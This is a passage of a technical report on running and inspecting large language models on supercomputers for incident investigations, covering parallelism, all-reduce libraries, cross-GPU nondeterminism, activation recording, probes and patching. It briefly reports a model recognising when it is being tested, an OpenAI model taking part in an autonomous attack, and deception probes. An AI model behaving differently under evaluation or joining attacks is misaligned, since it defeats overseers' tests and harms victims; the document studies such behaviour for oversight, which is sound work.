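A test of single matrix multiplications shows why the pipeline did badly at decoding. A pipeline stays busy by dividing the batch of conversations into smaller groups, so each multiplication handles fewer tokens. In prefill, halving the number of tokens cut the time from 108 milliseconds to 54. In decoding, it cut the time only from 0.614 to 0.574 milliseconds, whereas halving the slice of weights, as tensor parallelism does, cut it to 0.359. Singhania and colleagues attribute this to the fixed-size blocks in which GPUs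 multiply matrices, since a partly filled block takes as long as a full one. Memory speed probably contributes too, since an A100 needs about 0.47 milliseconds to read the 0.94 GB matrix however few tokens there are.

Tensor parallelism had the opposite problem. When the team doubled the GPUs from 8 to 16 on the decoding workload, computation time fell but communication time grew about 1.6-fold, which cancelled the gain. The cause was NCCL, the NVIDIA library that performs all-reduces in most AI software. It was very fast inside a node, but for messages of 512 KB to 1 MB between nodes it took 1.5 to 2 times as long as HPE's version of MPI, the library that simulation codes use.

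### A faster all-reduce

The team's replacement, NVRAR, keeps most of the traffic inside the nodes. The GPUs in a node first add up their vectors so that each holds a quarter of the node's total. Each GPU then exchanges its quarter with the matching GPUs in the other nodes. Finally, the GPUs in each node share their finished quarters.

The exchange between nodes uses a method called recursive doubling. With eight nodes, each node first swaps sums with its neighbour, so both hold the total for two nodes. It then swaps with a node two places away, which gives both the total for four, and then with one four places away, which gives both the total for all eight. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. NCCL can also use a tree, which sends sums up through the nodes and the result back down, so it needs twice as many steps. With four GPUs per node, the formulas give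 these numbers of network delays per all-reduce:

| Method | Formula | 4 nodes | 32 nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | 2(NG − 1) | 30 | 254 |
| Tree | 2 log₂ N | 4 | 10 |
| NVRAR | log₂ N | 2 | 5 |

NVRAR also saves time by attaching a four-byte flag to every four bytes of data, so the receiving GPU can detect immediately that the data has arrived, without a separate signal. The flags can as much as double the traffic between nodes, but the time saved is worth it when messages are small.

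For messages of 256 KB to 2 MB, NVRAR was 6% to 90% faster than NCCL on Perlmutter and up to 3.6 times as fast on Vista. For 64 KB and 128 KB messages, NVRAR was slower than NCCL on Perlmutter when the GPUs did nothing but all-reduces. In a real model, computation between the all-reduces hides some of the waiting, and the 70B model ran 1.3 times as fast with NVRAR even with 128 KB messages.

With 8 or 32 simultaneous conversations, Llama-3.1-405B finished the decoding workload 1.17 to 1.72 times as fast with NVRAR as with NCCL. An investigator running a single conversation would generate 32 KB messages between GPUs, smaller than any in the published comparison, so the gain in that case is unknown.

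The improvement was smaller under more ordinary conditions. When the team replayed 1,000 requests of varying lengths, the 70B model generated text 4–10% faster with NVRAR than with the best NCCL arrangement. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-235B on 16 GPUs, the gain was up to 14%.

### AMD and Intel equivalents

NVRAR cannot run on Frontier, El Capitan or Aurora without modification. It depends on NVSHMEM, an NVIDIA library that lets a GPU write directly into the memory of a GPU in another node. AMD and Intel have similar libraries, but AMD's does not officially support Slingshot.

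AMD's library is rocSHMEM. *Installing rocSHMEM* lists Frontier's MI250X and the MI300X, a close relative of El Capitan's chips, among the GPUs that AMD has fully tested. For transfers between nodes, however, the library requires one of three network cards, from AMD, Broadcom or NVIDIA. Bouteiller, Derochie and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Communication Libraries on AMD GPUs* that a GPU has to prepare its instructions in the card's own format, so each type of card needs its own code. Many rocSHMEM functions closely resemble NVSHMEM's, so translating NVRAR to rocSHMEM would probably be easier than adding support for Slingshot.

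rocSHMEM can also pass requests through the node's processor to MPI. AMD describes unsupported versions of MPI as experimental, but this route might work on Slingshot. The detour through the processor would add delay, which NVRAR exists to avoid. HPE has its own library of this kind, which can handle GPU memory, but in a presentation HPE (2025) listed transfers started by the GPU as future work.

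Aurora is in a better position. *Intel® SHMEM* (2024) describes a library that lets Intel's GPUs start transfers themselves, with a design based on Aurora's. Intel (2025) announced it as a fully validated product, and the build instructions for its underlying software cover Slingshot. Nobody appears to have published an all-reduce like NVRAR for it, so someone would still have to write one.

A simpler option for AMD machines is to use MPI between nodes, since the open-source version already uses recursive doubling for small messages. Singhania and colleagues rejected MPI partly because it does not work with CUDA Graphs, NVIDIA's form of recorded GPU routines. ALCF's instructions for Aurora switch such routines off, and investigators who did the same would avoid that problem.

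### Running a model service at Sandia

*Experience Deploying Containerized GenAI Services at an HPC Center* (Beltre, Ogden and Pedretti, 2025) describes what it took at Sandia National Laboratories to get a large model running for other people to use. The team ran vLLM in containers on three clusters. Each node has four NVIDIA H100s on Hops, two H100s on Goodall, and four MI300As on El Dorado, the same as on El Capitan. Goodall runs Kubernetes, which keeps services running and restarts them after a crash, while the other two use batch schedulers.

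The staff first download the model's complete repository, including its licence, and copy it to storage that all the clusters can reach. They keep the vLLM container in a local registry. After the initial download, everything works offline if the user sets several options that stop the software from looking for an internet connection. The user then starts the container, and a large model can take 30 minutes or more to load. One person can connect through an encrypted tunnel. If several people need access, or the service has to run longer than the normal job limit, an operator reconfigures the node so that outside traffic can reach it.

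The same container ran on Hops and Goodall, but El Dorado needed a version that AMD had built. With Apptainer, a common container program on supercomputers, vLLM crashed at startup under the default settings because it expected administrator rights inside the container. When many nodes fetched the container at once, the registry became a bottleneck. The heavy use also exposed a network fault, and a simple routing change made transfers from storage to Hops ten times as fast.

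#### One node of MI300As

The MI300A tests used only one node. They ran Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token and has about 200 GB of weights. The El Dorado node generated 48 tokens a second for one user and at most 1,899 in total. A Hops node generated 103 tokens a second for one user and at most 4,313 in total.

These may be the closest published figures to El Capitan's speed at running a language model. The Sandia team used more or less default settings, and software probably explains most of the gap, since the two kinds of node read memory at similar speeds. Fetching Scout's active weights takes about 2.4 milliseconds per token at the bandwidth Livermore measured on the MI300A, but El Dorado took 21 milliseconds per token.

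#### Llama-3.1-405B on four nodes

The larger model ran only on Hops, using four nodes with tensor parallelism within each node and pipeline parallelism between them. Beltre and colleagues tried three runs. One crashed with 512 simultaneous requests, one finished, and scheduled maintenance cut the third short. The complete run produced 12.5 tokens per second for one user and at most 1,256 per second across all simultaneous requests.

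Others have also struggled to run models across nodes. Singhania and colleagues had to use an older vLLM engine for some pipeline tests because the current one kept hanging. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes an effort to serve GLM-5, a large open-weight model, on two nodes with eight NVIDIA GPUs in total. The team tried several setups and dropped NVIDIA's ready-made container because it had no version for the nodes' Arm processors. The work was still in progress at the time of writing.

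Beltre and colleagues conclude that extra nodes add memory but generally do not improve speed. Their run did not use the cluster's InfiniBand network, which they had not yet got working, but this probably slowed generation only slightly for a single user. If each H100 reads its memory at 3.35 TB/s, the four nodes, running one after another, need about 60 milliseconds to read the 810 GB of weights. Each token took 80 milliseconds, so most of the time came from running the nodes in sequence. Their conclusion therefore applies mainly to pipelines. Tensor parallelism across nodes can improve speed somewhat, as on Perlmutter, but only with a fast all-reduce.

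### Which split for which task

Mirzaei and Mitra found that pipelines suit prefill and tensor parallelism suits decoding, based on tests with eight A100s in one server. With 128 simultaneous requests, communication took up nearly 40% of prefill time under eight-way tensor parallelism. Any network between nodes is much slower than the server's internal links, so pipelines should have an even larger advantage in prefill when a model is split across nodes.

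Scoring an existing log and recording activations on it are prefill tasks, so they suit a pipeline between nodes. For a log of 100,000 tokens, each all-reduce in Llama-3.1-405B combines 3.3 GB per GPU. If each layer were split across four nodes with 100 GB/s each, the 252 ring all-reduces would take about 15 seconds to move their data. A pipeline would take about 0.1 seconds and would also keep each layer's activations within one node.

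Thousands of reruns involve mostly decoding, but a pipeline handles them well enough if many run at once. On Hops, 3,000 reruns of 1,000 tokens each would take nearly three days if run one at a time, but about 40 minutes at the highest speed measured. In the Perlmutter tests with 256 simultaneous requests, tensor parallelism with NVRAR was only 15–20% faster than a pipeline. Once a model fits, extra nodes are more useful for running more copies than for splitting one copy further.

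Live work slows down the most because there are no other conversations to fill the idle time. At 12.5 tokens a second, a model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it acts takes 67 minutes. An investigator who alters an activation would have to wait that long each time to see the effect.

Tensor parallelism across nodes can shorten the wait because all the nodes read their weights at once. It is worthwhile only if the time saved exceeds the extra time for all-reduces over the network. A rough calculation from peak memory speeds gives the most that each all-reduce can add before the advantage disappears:

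| Model in BF16 | Reading weights, pipeline | Reading weights, tensor | All-reduces per token | Break-even per all-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-405B, four Hops nodes | 60 ms | 15 ms | 252 | 180 µs |
| Llama-3.1-405B, two Frontier nodes | 63 ms | 32 ms | 252 | 125 µs |
| Kimi-K2.5, five Frontier nodes | 5 ms | 1 ms | 122 | 33 µs |

At 5 microseconds per network step, a tree across two Frontier nodes adds about 10 microseconds, so tensor parallelism should clearly help Llama-3.1-405B. A tree across five nodes adds about 30 microseconds, which would cancel nearly all of the gain for Kimi-K2.5. Most of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models, which read so few weights per token that tensor parallelism can save little time. For them, a pipeline is the safer choice even in a live session.

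Keeping the model within one node is better still when the number format makes it small enough to fit, as FP8 does for Llama-3.1-405B on El Capitan.

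## Reproducing and examining a model's behaviour on shared research computers

Once a model is running, an investigator wants to see it repeat what it did in the incident. Because of rounding, the same weights and prompt can produce different replies, even under greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. An investigator who doesn't know how much variation rounding causes could mistake it for a change in the model, or dismiss a real change as rounding.

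### Why the same model gives different replies

Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, because the sum of the two small numbers exceeds half a step. Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that still gives 1. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why a model's replies depend on the hardware.

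Each number inside a large model is a sum of thousands of products. Different chips add these products in different orders, and software libraries switch to a different routine when the batch size changes. Splitting a layer across eight GPUs instead of four also changes which partial sums the GPUs combine. Lower-precision number formats make the rounding errors larger.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 12 setups that differed in the type of NVIDIA GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. In BF16 with greedy decoding, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, and the length of its replies to the same question typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. Computing in FP32 removed both variations on that test.

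One of their examples shows how small the trigger can be. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software converts these scores to probabilities. In one arrangement, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the reply diverged. The first two probabilities correspond to logits 0.125 apart, which is the spacing between adjacent BF16 values from 16 to 32. If the logits fell in that range, a single rounding step changed the word.

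A developer's service processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch can change a model's reply. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 25% of replies changed between runs on the same GPU because of the batch alone. Nobody can normally reconstruct the batch that was running at the time of an incident, so even the developer might not get the same reply again on its own machines.

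### Drift between NVIDIA's chips and Frontier's

The closest measurement to a replay on Frontier comes from Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*. They ran the same weights on an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI210, which has the same architecture as Frontier's MI250X. The table shows how often the two chips agreed in BF16.

| Model | Logits identical to the last bit | Same top five tokens in the same order | Whole replies identical |
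| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jais 8B | 9.3% | 66.5% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 80.3% | 16.4% |
| OLMoE (mixture of experts) | 14.2% | 69.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE (mixture of experts) | 5.6% | 66.8% | 0.8% |

The last column depends heavily on length. Jais's replies averaged 12.5 tokens, while OLMoE's ran to 1,024. Neither the bits nor the text is a good measure of whether two machines are running the same model, because both change too easily. Test scores change too little. When the team changed the number format on the AMD chip, accuracy moved by less than one percentage point, although the probabilities changed considerably.

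To find the source of the mismatch, the team repeated one matrix multiplication in several ways. The two vendors' standard routines disagreed on 95% of the outputs. A routine that fixed the order in which the GPU combined blocks of the matrix did not reduce the disagreement. When each chip added the products one at a time in a set order, all 15,552 outputs matched. The disagreement therefore arises inside the circuits that multiply matrices, where users cannot control the order of addition. Running a whole model one addition at a time would be far too slow.

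Higher precision on the replay machine does not always bring the results closer to the original. For Jais, computing in FP32 on the AMD chip cut the squared error in the logits by 43% but took about three times as long. Leaving the feed-forward parts in BF16 kept 94% of that improvement and took only 30% more time. For both mixture-of-experts models, however, FP32 moved the logits further from the NVIDIA original. In OLMoE's first layer, the two chips chose the same experts 99.5% of the time in BF16, but only 92.9% when the AMD chip used FP32. Once a token goes to a different expert, the difference affects every later layer.

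This matters for running FP8 models on Frontier, which would keep the activations in BF16. The more precise arithmetic could send some tokens to different experts, so an investigator should also try imitating the developer's rounding. If the developer had logged the expert choices, the software could also force the replay to use them. With eight experts chosen per layer and 61 layers, this log would take only about 1 KB per token.

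FP32 is more useful for testing whether a model has been ported correctly. When both chips computed in FP32, 98.4% of OLMoE's replies were identical. A team could run an open model in FP32 on both an NVIDIA server and the laboratory's machine. If many replies differed, a software error would be more likely to be the cause than rounding.

Cooper and colleagues wrote routines that fix the order of addition for most of a model's arithmetic. The routines gave identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, except in parts of the model they did not cover, such as attention. The method should work on any chip that follows the standard rules for FP32 arithmetic, but the team has not tested it on another vendor's chips.

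### Telling drift from a real difference

Cooper and colleagues also explain when rounding changes a word. This depends on the margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits. With a margin of 0.1, the first token is about 1.1 times as likely as the second, and with a margin of 4, about 55 times as likely. Greedy decoding picks a different token only if changing hardware shifts the margin by more than its original size.

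In their BF16 tests, the median shift between GPUs was 0.063. Most margins were far larger, with a median of 4 to 19 depending on the model, but about 1% were below 0.1. For small values, the chance that a margin is below x is roughly 0.1x. Only half of the shifts favour the second token, so the chance of a different word is about

½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.3% per token.

If each token independently has a 0.3% chance of changing, the chance of at least one change over L tokens is 1 − (1 − 0.003)^L, which is about 26% for a reply of 100 tokens and 95% for one of 1,000. After the first change the model is continuing a different text, so comparing the rest word by word means little.

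Scoring the recorded log instead of generating a new reply avoids this problem, because each token then follows the same text on both machines. If the original used greedy decoding, each recorded token should have the highest logit in the replay or fall just short of it. A shortfall of 0.1 is ordinary drift, but one of 3 is about fifty times the typical shift, so the investigator should look for a wrong prompt, wrong weights or a fault in the port.

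Most services choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a recorded token often isn't the most likely one. The best check compares the reproduced model's probabilities with those the developer logged at the time. Without those logs, an investigator can compare how improbable the recorded tokens were on average with how uncertain the model's predictions were. If the service sampled from the unmodified probabilities, the two values should nearly match over a long text.

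The same comparison can test whether a developer has handed over the right model. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that compared outputs to detect when a provider had switched to a cheaper or less precise version. The paper itself looks at token probabilities instead of text. Changing the format of the stored weights leaves a trace. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) attributes about 12 percentage points of the disagreement between BF16 and FP16 runs to rounding in the weights, which more precise arithmetic cannot undo.

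The prompt can also differ without anyone noticing. Llama-3.2's template inserts the current date into the hidden instructions at the start of each conversation. Cooper and colleagues found that tests running past midnight could produce differences on up to 37.6% of problems that otherwise had none. An investigator therefore needs the exact tokens that entered the model, including the date.

Machines don't need to agree exactly for researchers to measure how often the model repeats the harmful act. Rounding barely affects random sampling, since a shift of 0.063 in the log-odds changes a 50% chance to about 51.6%. If the model does something in 30 of 3,000 reruns on one machine, 35 on another would be normal variation, but 60 would need an explanation. Small shifts in probability can still add up over a long chain of reasoning, so it would be worth repeating the test with a different batch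 size.

### What recording activations costs

Knowing that a model repeats an act does not explain it. Most methods for finding the cause start by recording activations, and the storage they need is

tokens × layers × numbers per vector × vectors per layer × bytes per number.

Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's V3 family have 61 layers and a width of 7,168, so one BF16 vector per layer takes 61 × 7,168 × 2 bytes, or about 0.87 MB per token. The vector is normally the residual stream, the running total to which every part of a layer adds its result.

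| What the investigator keeps | 100,000-token log | 1 million tokens | 3 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vector from one layer | 1.4 GB | 14 GB | 43 TB |
| One vector from each of 61 layers | 87 GB | 0.87 TB | 2.6 PB |
| Three vectors from each of 61 layers | 262 GB | 2.6 TB | 7.9 PB |

The third row includes the separate results of the attention and feed-forward parts. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) use the same formula in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*. For 1,500 tokens in Llama-3.1-70B, they calculate about 2 GB for each kind of vector.

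Attention patterns, which show how much each token drew on every earlier one, take up space that grows with the square of the text's length. In a log of 100,000 tokens, the pattern for one attention head takes about 10 GB. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads in each layer, so saving all the patterns would take 78 TB. Saving them only for the token at which the model made its decision would take 1.6 GB.

### Probes and lenses

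A probe is a simple classifier that looks for one property in an activation vector, such as whether the model represents a statement as false. It multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds the results, so a probe for a model with a width of 7,168 needs little more than 7,168 weights. Storing a vector from each of 61 layers for 2,000 labelled examples takes under 2 GB. Training on them takes seconds or minutes, and most of the computing time goes to running the model to collect the activations.

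In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) trained probes to recognise toxic comments from the activations of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Each run used 2,000 comments and took about four minutes on a laptop. The probes scored a toxic comment above a harmless one 82% to 85% of the time. Khatri warns that a probe can learn a shortcut and that its accuracy may not carry over to other kinds of text. For example, a deception probe trained on short role-playing exercises might fail on a long log of computer commands.

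A lens converts an activation into the tokens that the model seems closest to predicting at that point, so it needs no labelled examples. The logit lens does this by applying the model's own final step to an earlier layer. A trained lens first applies a learned correction, since early layers may represent information differently. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) reduced the resources needed to train these corrections. For Llama-3.1-405B, a full set for 126 layers would have 33.8 billion parameters, while the paper's version has 266 million.

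They ran eight training steps of this version on 96 NVIDIA A100s. This showed that the training works at that size, but eight steps are far too few to show whether the finished lenses would be useful. The results for smaller models are more informative: on five tasks, their lenses detected hidden malicious instructions in a prompt almost perfectly. In a model with 8 billion parameters, however, altering the activations tended to reduce toxicity least in the parts where the lenses detected it most, so finding a property in an activation does not show that the property caused the behaviour.

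### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching directly tests whether an activation affects a model's decision. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The investigator runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and records the activations from one. While the model processes the other prompt, the software replaces one activation with its recorded counterpart. If the model's decision changes, that activation carried information that affected the decision.

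The investigator needs to store only the vectors to swap, which take little space, but must run the model again for each swap. Testing every layer at every token of a 100,000-token log would take 6.1 million runs. At ten seconds each, about the time the MI250 server described earlier would need to read such a log, this would take nearly two years on one copy of the model. Testing 20 selected tokens in all 61 layers would take under three and a half hours. Swaps near the end of the log can be much faster, since the engine can reuse the key-value cache for all the text before the change.

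A result from one pair of prompts may not hold for others. Earlier researchers had said that one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small research model, attends to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues tested this on 150 ordinary texts and found that the head gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time. An investigator who has explained a harmful act from one log should therefore test the explanation on new prompts before relying on it.

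### Breaking activations into features

Probes and patching require some idea of what to look for, and a sparse autoencoder can help researchers find candidates. It learns to rebuild each activation from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers look at the texts that activate each feature and try to describe what it represents. Features often correspond to recognisable concepts, but they are not guaranteed to.

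The autoencoder is not very large. With 100,000 features for a width of 7,168, it has about 1.4 billion weights, and training takes about 23 GB of memory at 16 bytes per weight. Collecting enough activations is more demanding. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes saving activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, for 3 billion tokens. Compression reduced the data from the 43 TB in the table to about 33 TB.

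Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 PB of data while producing Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for models of up to 27 billion parameters. This is more than a quarter of the capacity of El Capitan's main file system. The project covered every size of Gemma 3, whereas an investigation would cover one model and perhaps a few layers. A team can also avoid storing activations by training the autoencoder while the model runs, but it then has to rerun the model for every new attempt.

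Goodfire reports that turning features up or down changed the model's reasoning while it was writing. An investigator could use this method to test whether a feature mattered to the harmful act. However, an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may have no feature for a rare concept, so failing to find one would not show that the model lacked the concept.

### Tracing influence with gradients

Gradients give a quick estimate of what millions of patches would do. For each activation, the estimated effect of a swap is

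(activation from the other run − original activation) × gradient,

added up over the 7,168 numbers in the vector. The investigator runs both prompts forward and one of them backward, and then has an estimate for every layer and token. Saving the gradients takes as much storage as saving the activations, so a 100,000-token log needs another 87 GB, in addition to the working memory that the backward pass requires.

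The formula assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation, which is reliable only for small changes. It can also miss a large effect in a mixture-of-experts model, because it does not account for a swap that sends a token to a different expert. Investigators should use it to choose the most promising activations, then patch those individually.

### Sharing one model among many researchers

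Few research groups can run a very large model themselves. The U.S. National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), whose team includes researchers at Northeastern University, keeps open-weight models loaded and lets many people experiment on the same copy. Users write their experiments with NNsight, a tool based on PyTorch.

An NNsight user writes code that names the activations to read or change. NNsight sends these instructions to the server rather than running the code immediately. The server carries them out as the model processes the prompt, then returns the results. An unsigned online guide, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes the service as suitable for models of 405 billion parameters or more.

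The same design could let outside experts study a closed model without receiving its weights. But NNsight can read a model's weights as well as its activations, so the operators would have to block requests for the weights. They would also have to limit how much activation data each user could take away.

#### The European pilot

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a European version at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Its main server had eight NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. Sixteen researchers from seven countries, chosen from 29 applicants, used the system between 12 May and 25 June 2025. They worked mostly with GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. The largest model on the main server had 70 billion parameters and needed five of the eight GPUs.

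Near the end, use grew to more than 700 requests in one day. The server handled most of them, but some requests failed and models occasionally froze. Models spread over several GPUs sometimes crashed when different parts of the program used the same weights. Two models could not share a GPU, so much of the memory went unused. The 8-billion-parameter model occupied two GPUs, although its weights take only 16 GB in BF16.

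Downloading activations could take up to 30 minutes. The problem would be worse for a trillion-parameter model, where the 87 GB from a single log would take about 12 minutes even over a steady connection of one gigabit a second. An investigator should run probes on the server and download only the scores, as some of the pilot's users wanted to do.

### Capturing activations inside an inference engine

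Standard research tools are slow on large models, so several teams have added activation recording to the engines that normally serve these models. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026), an IBM project of this kind, describes current engines' support for reading and changing activations as limited. Much of the difficulty comes from the optimisations that make an engine fast. An engine joins tokens from unrelated conversations into one long list, splits long prompts into pieces and changes the arrangement at every step, so recording software has to work out which conversation and position each vector belongs to.

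The recording can also be wrong without any error message. Khatri found that for Llama models, vLLM leaves the last addition in each layer for the next layer to perform. The obvious way to record the residual stream therefore captures only the feed-forward part's output. *Undercurrent* performs the missing addition, and Khatri checked the results against a slower, simpler program. An investigator should run the same check on any new model, because a probe would still produce scores if it were given the wrong vectors.

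*Undercurrent* is still experimental with vLLM. Khatri has validated it only when a single process runs the model, so it is not ready for models that need several GPUs. It caused no measurable slowdown, but Khatri tested this only with GPT-2 on a laptop processor, where the model itself ran slowly.

Goodfire's modified version of SGLang is much closer to what an investigation needs. It ran Kimi K2 Thinking across eight GPUs and recorded the vectors just after the GPUs had combined their results, when each GPU held a complete copy. The software copied the vectors to a spare area of GPU memory, and separate processes moved them to disk while the model kept running. Each eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens a second. At that speed, one node would read a 100,000-token log in about seven seconds, and ten nodes could process 3 billion tokens in six hours. Goodfire does not report the speed without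 recording.

The UK government publishes *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in that works on models split across several nodes. Its developers ran Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, on 16 NVIDIA H100s in four nodes. Applying three lie-detection probes to 371 conversations took under four and a half minutes. They measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, OPT-30B, which generated text about 20% more slowly when the plug-in recorded one layer. The slowdown could be different for a trillion-parameter model running across several nodes.

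*vLLM-Lens* can record and alter only the residual stream, so an investigator who wanted to study individual attention heads would need to extend it. It also moves recorded activations to CPU memory. On El Capitan, that memory also holds the model, so a long recording could leave too little room for the key-value cache.

Its developers have a good reason for working at this size. They cite Read and colleagues, who in 2026 found signs that Kimi K2.5 could recognise when it was being tested, but did not find such signs in smaller models. An investigator who studied a smaller relative instead of the model itself could miss this behaviour.

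Desai and colleagues recorded every layer of Llama-3.1-70B on four RTX A6000s while it generated about 20 tokens a second. They claim that recording does not slow the model, but they compare their method only with another recording program, which it outperformed by up to 41 times on a smaller model. The caption of one speed table still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results. They show that recording across several GPUs is practical, but not how much it slows the model.

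### Tools on AMD and Intel accelerators

The basic operations work on AMD's chips. Fuadi and colleagues recorded layer outputs and choices of expert on the MI210 for models of up to about 8 billion parameters. They also trained small models on AMD hardware, and training requires computing gradients.

Heithoff and colleagues moved the core of eDIF to a university cluster with eight AMD MI300X accelerators, which are closely related to El Capitan's chips. Most of the PyTorch code ran after small changes, such as replacing NVIDIA's communication library with AMD's. The cluster's restrictions caused more trouble than its chips did. The team had to rewrite much of the setup for Apptainer because the cluster did not allow Docker, the container system that NDIF uses. Jobs also had fixed time limits, although the service was designed to run continuously. The team did not complete a full deployment,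 so the port shows that the software can run on AMD's chips but not that it would run reliably for many users.

*vLLM-Lens* and *Undercurrent* report tests only on NVIDIA GPUs or ordinary processors. Both tools attach to a model through standard PyTorch functions, so they should be easier to move to other hardware than tools with their own GPU code. Pettyjohn and colleagues, for example, wrote a routine in NVIDIA's CUDA that cut one calculation's memory use from 68.7 GB to 0.15 GB. To run that calculation on Frontier or Aurora, someone would have to translate the routine or accept much higher memory use.

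None of these teams reports a test on Intel's accelerators. On Aurora, the first obstacle could be the engine's version rather than the chip, because *Undercurrent* requires vLLM 0.28 and Argonne's standard software has 0.15.0. A team could instead attach its own recording code to a model written in ordinary PyTorch. This would be much slower than a modified engine but enough to record a few logs.

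## Venado and OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchips, which each combine an Arm processor with a GPU. Most teams that built tools for recording activations tested them on NVIDIA GPUs, which Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan lack. Venado has also run a closed OpenAI model since 2025, which makes it the closest precedent for a government investigation of such a model.

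### From the agreement to o3

In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published on 30 January, OpenAI promised to work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado for researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The o-series are reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) likewise reported that both companies would deploy the model. OpenAI does not explain Microsoft's role. If Microsoft supplied some of the software that runs the model, an investigation might need its help too.

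Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3 on 28 August, though the National Nuclear Security Administration's version of the same statement mentions only the o-series. OpenAI had delivered the weights in May, in locked metal briefcases and with armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 report based on a visit to the laboratory. Even with a willing developer, more than three months passed between the original announcement and the delivery.

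Vox reports that researchers first used o3 for many kinds of science, and that the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network in August so that they could use it for weapons research. Los Alamos National Laboratory says only that the machine moved to a classified network "earlier this year". If the August date is right, o3 ran for about three months before the move. The move cut off several open research projects, which is one reason Los Alamos is getting two more machines, Mission and Vision. According to NNSA (2026), Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both with NVIDIA chips.

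Staff at the three laboratories type questions to the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised at "how fast people became dependent on it". An investigation that needed many of Venado's nodes would therefore compete with a popular service and with weapons calculations.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has added newer models. A later Los Alamos National Laboratory headline, marking one year of the partnership, mentions increased use of "super intelligence models" on Venado. The plural is weak evidence of newer models, because the August 2025 announcement also used the word "models" and named only o3.

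Other parts of the government got newer models through ChatGPT Enterprise. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reports that GPT-5.6 became available there for government work in August 2026, weeks after one of OpenAI's advanced models took part in an autonomous attack. Agencies that use this service send their prompts to OpenAI and never hold the weights. The only closed model that Los Alamos has named as being on Venado is more than a year older than the models an investigator of that attack would want.

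### Two kinds of memory

Vox puts Venado's speed at about 10 exaflops, yet the machine ranked only 22nd in the world at the time. That is 3.9 quadrillion operations a second per superchip, which is NVIDIA's advertised FP8 peak for models in which half the weights are zeros in a fixed pattern. The peak for ordinary models is half that. In double precision, Venado reaches only about 0.1 exaflops, judging by Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with the same superchips. *Apertus* (2025) reports a measured speed of 434 petaflops for Alps, using 10,752 superchips.

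Hewlett Packard Enterprise built both machines from its Cray EX line. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes Alps nodes with four superchips each, and Venado's nodes probably have the same layout. The table assumes that they do, and that Venado uses the original version of the superchip, which has 96 GB of HBM for the GPU and at least 120 GB of slower memory for the CPU.

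| Where the data is | Peak bandwidth to one GPU |
| --- | --- |
| Its own HBM | 4,000 GB/s |
| The memory of its own processor | 450 GB/s |
| Another superchip in the node | 150 GB/s |
| Another node | 25 GB/s |

A node then has 384 GB of HBM, less than a node on any of the other three machines. A trillion-parameter model needs six nodes in BF16 and three in FP8. The whole machine could hold about a hundred BF16 copies.

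These nodes stand out because their GPU can read the processor's memory directly, at up to 450 GB/s, compared with 36 GB/s for half a Frontier accelerator (second row of the table). A model slightly too large for the HBM can therefore use the processor's memory for the excess and still run at a usable speed.

Kimi-K2.5's weights, for example, occupy 500 GB in 4-bit form. One node could keep 350 GB of them in HBM, with a little room for the key-value cache, and the other 150 GB in processor memory. If the model uses its experts evenly, 4.8 of the 16 GB it needs for each token come from processor memory. Fetching them over four links takes 2.7 milliseconds, and reading the rest from HBM takes 0.7. Each token therefore takes at least 3.4 milliseconds, compared with 1 millisecond if all the weights were in HBM. That is fast enough for reading a few replies, but an investigator who needs thousands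 of reruns would do better to ask for a second node.

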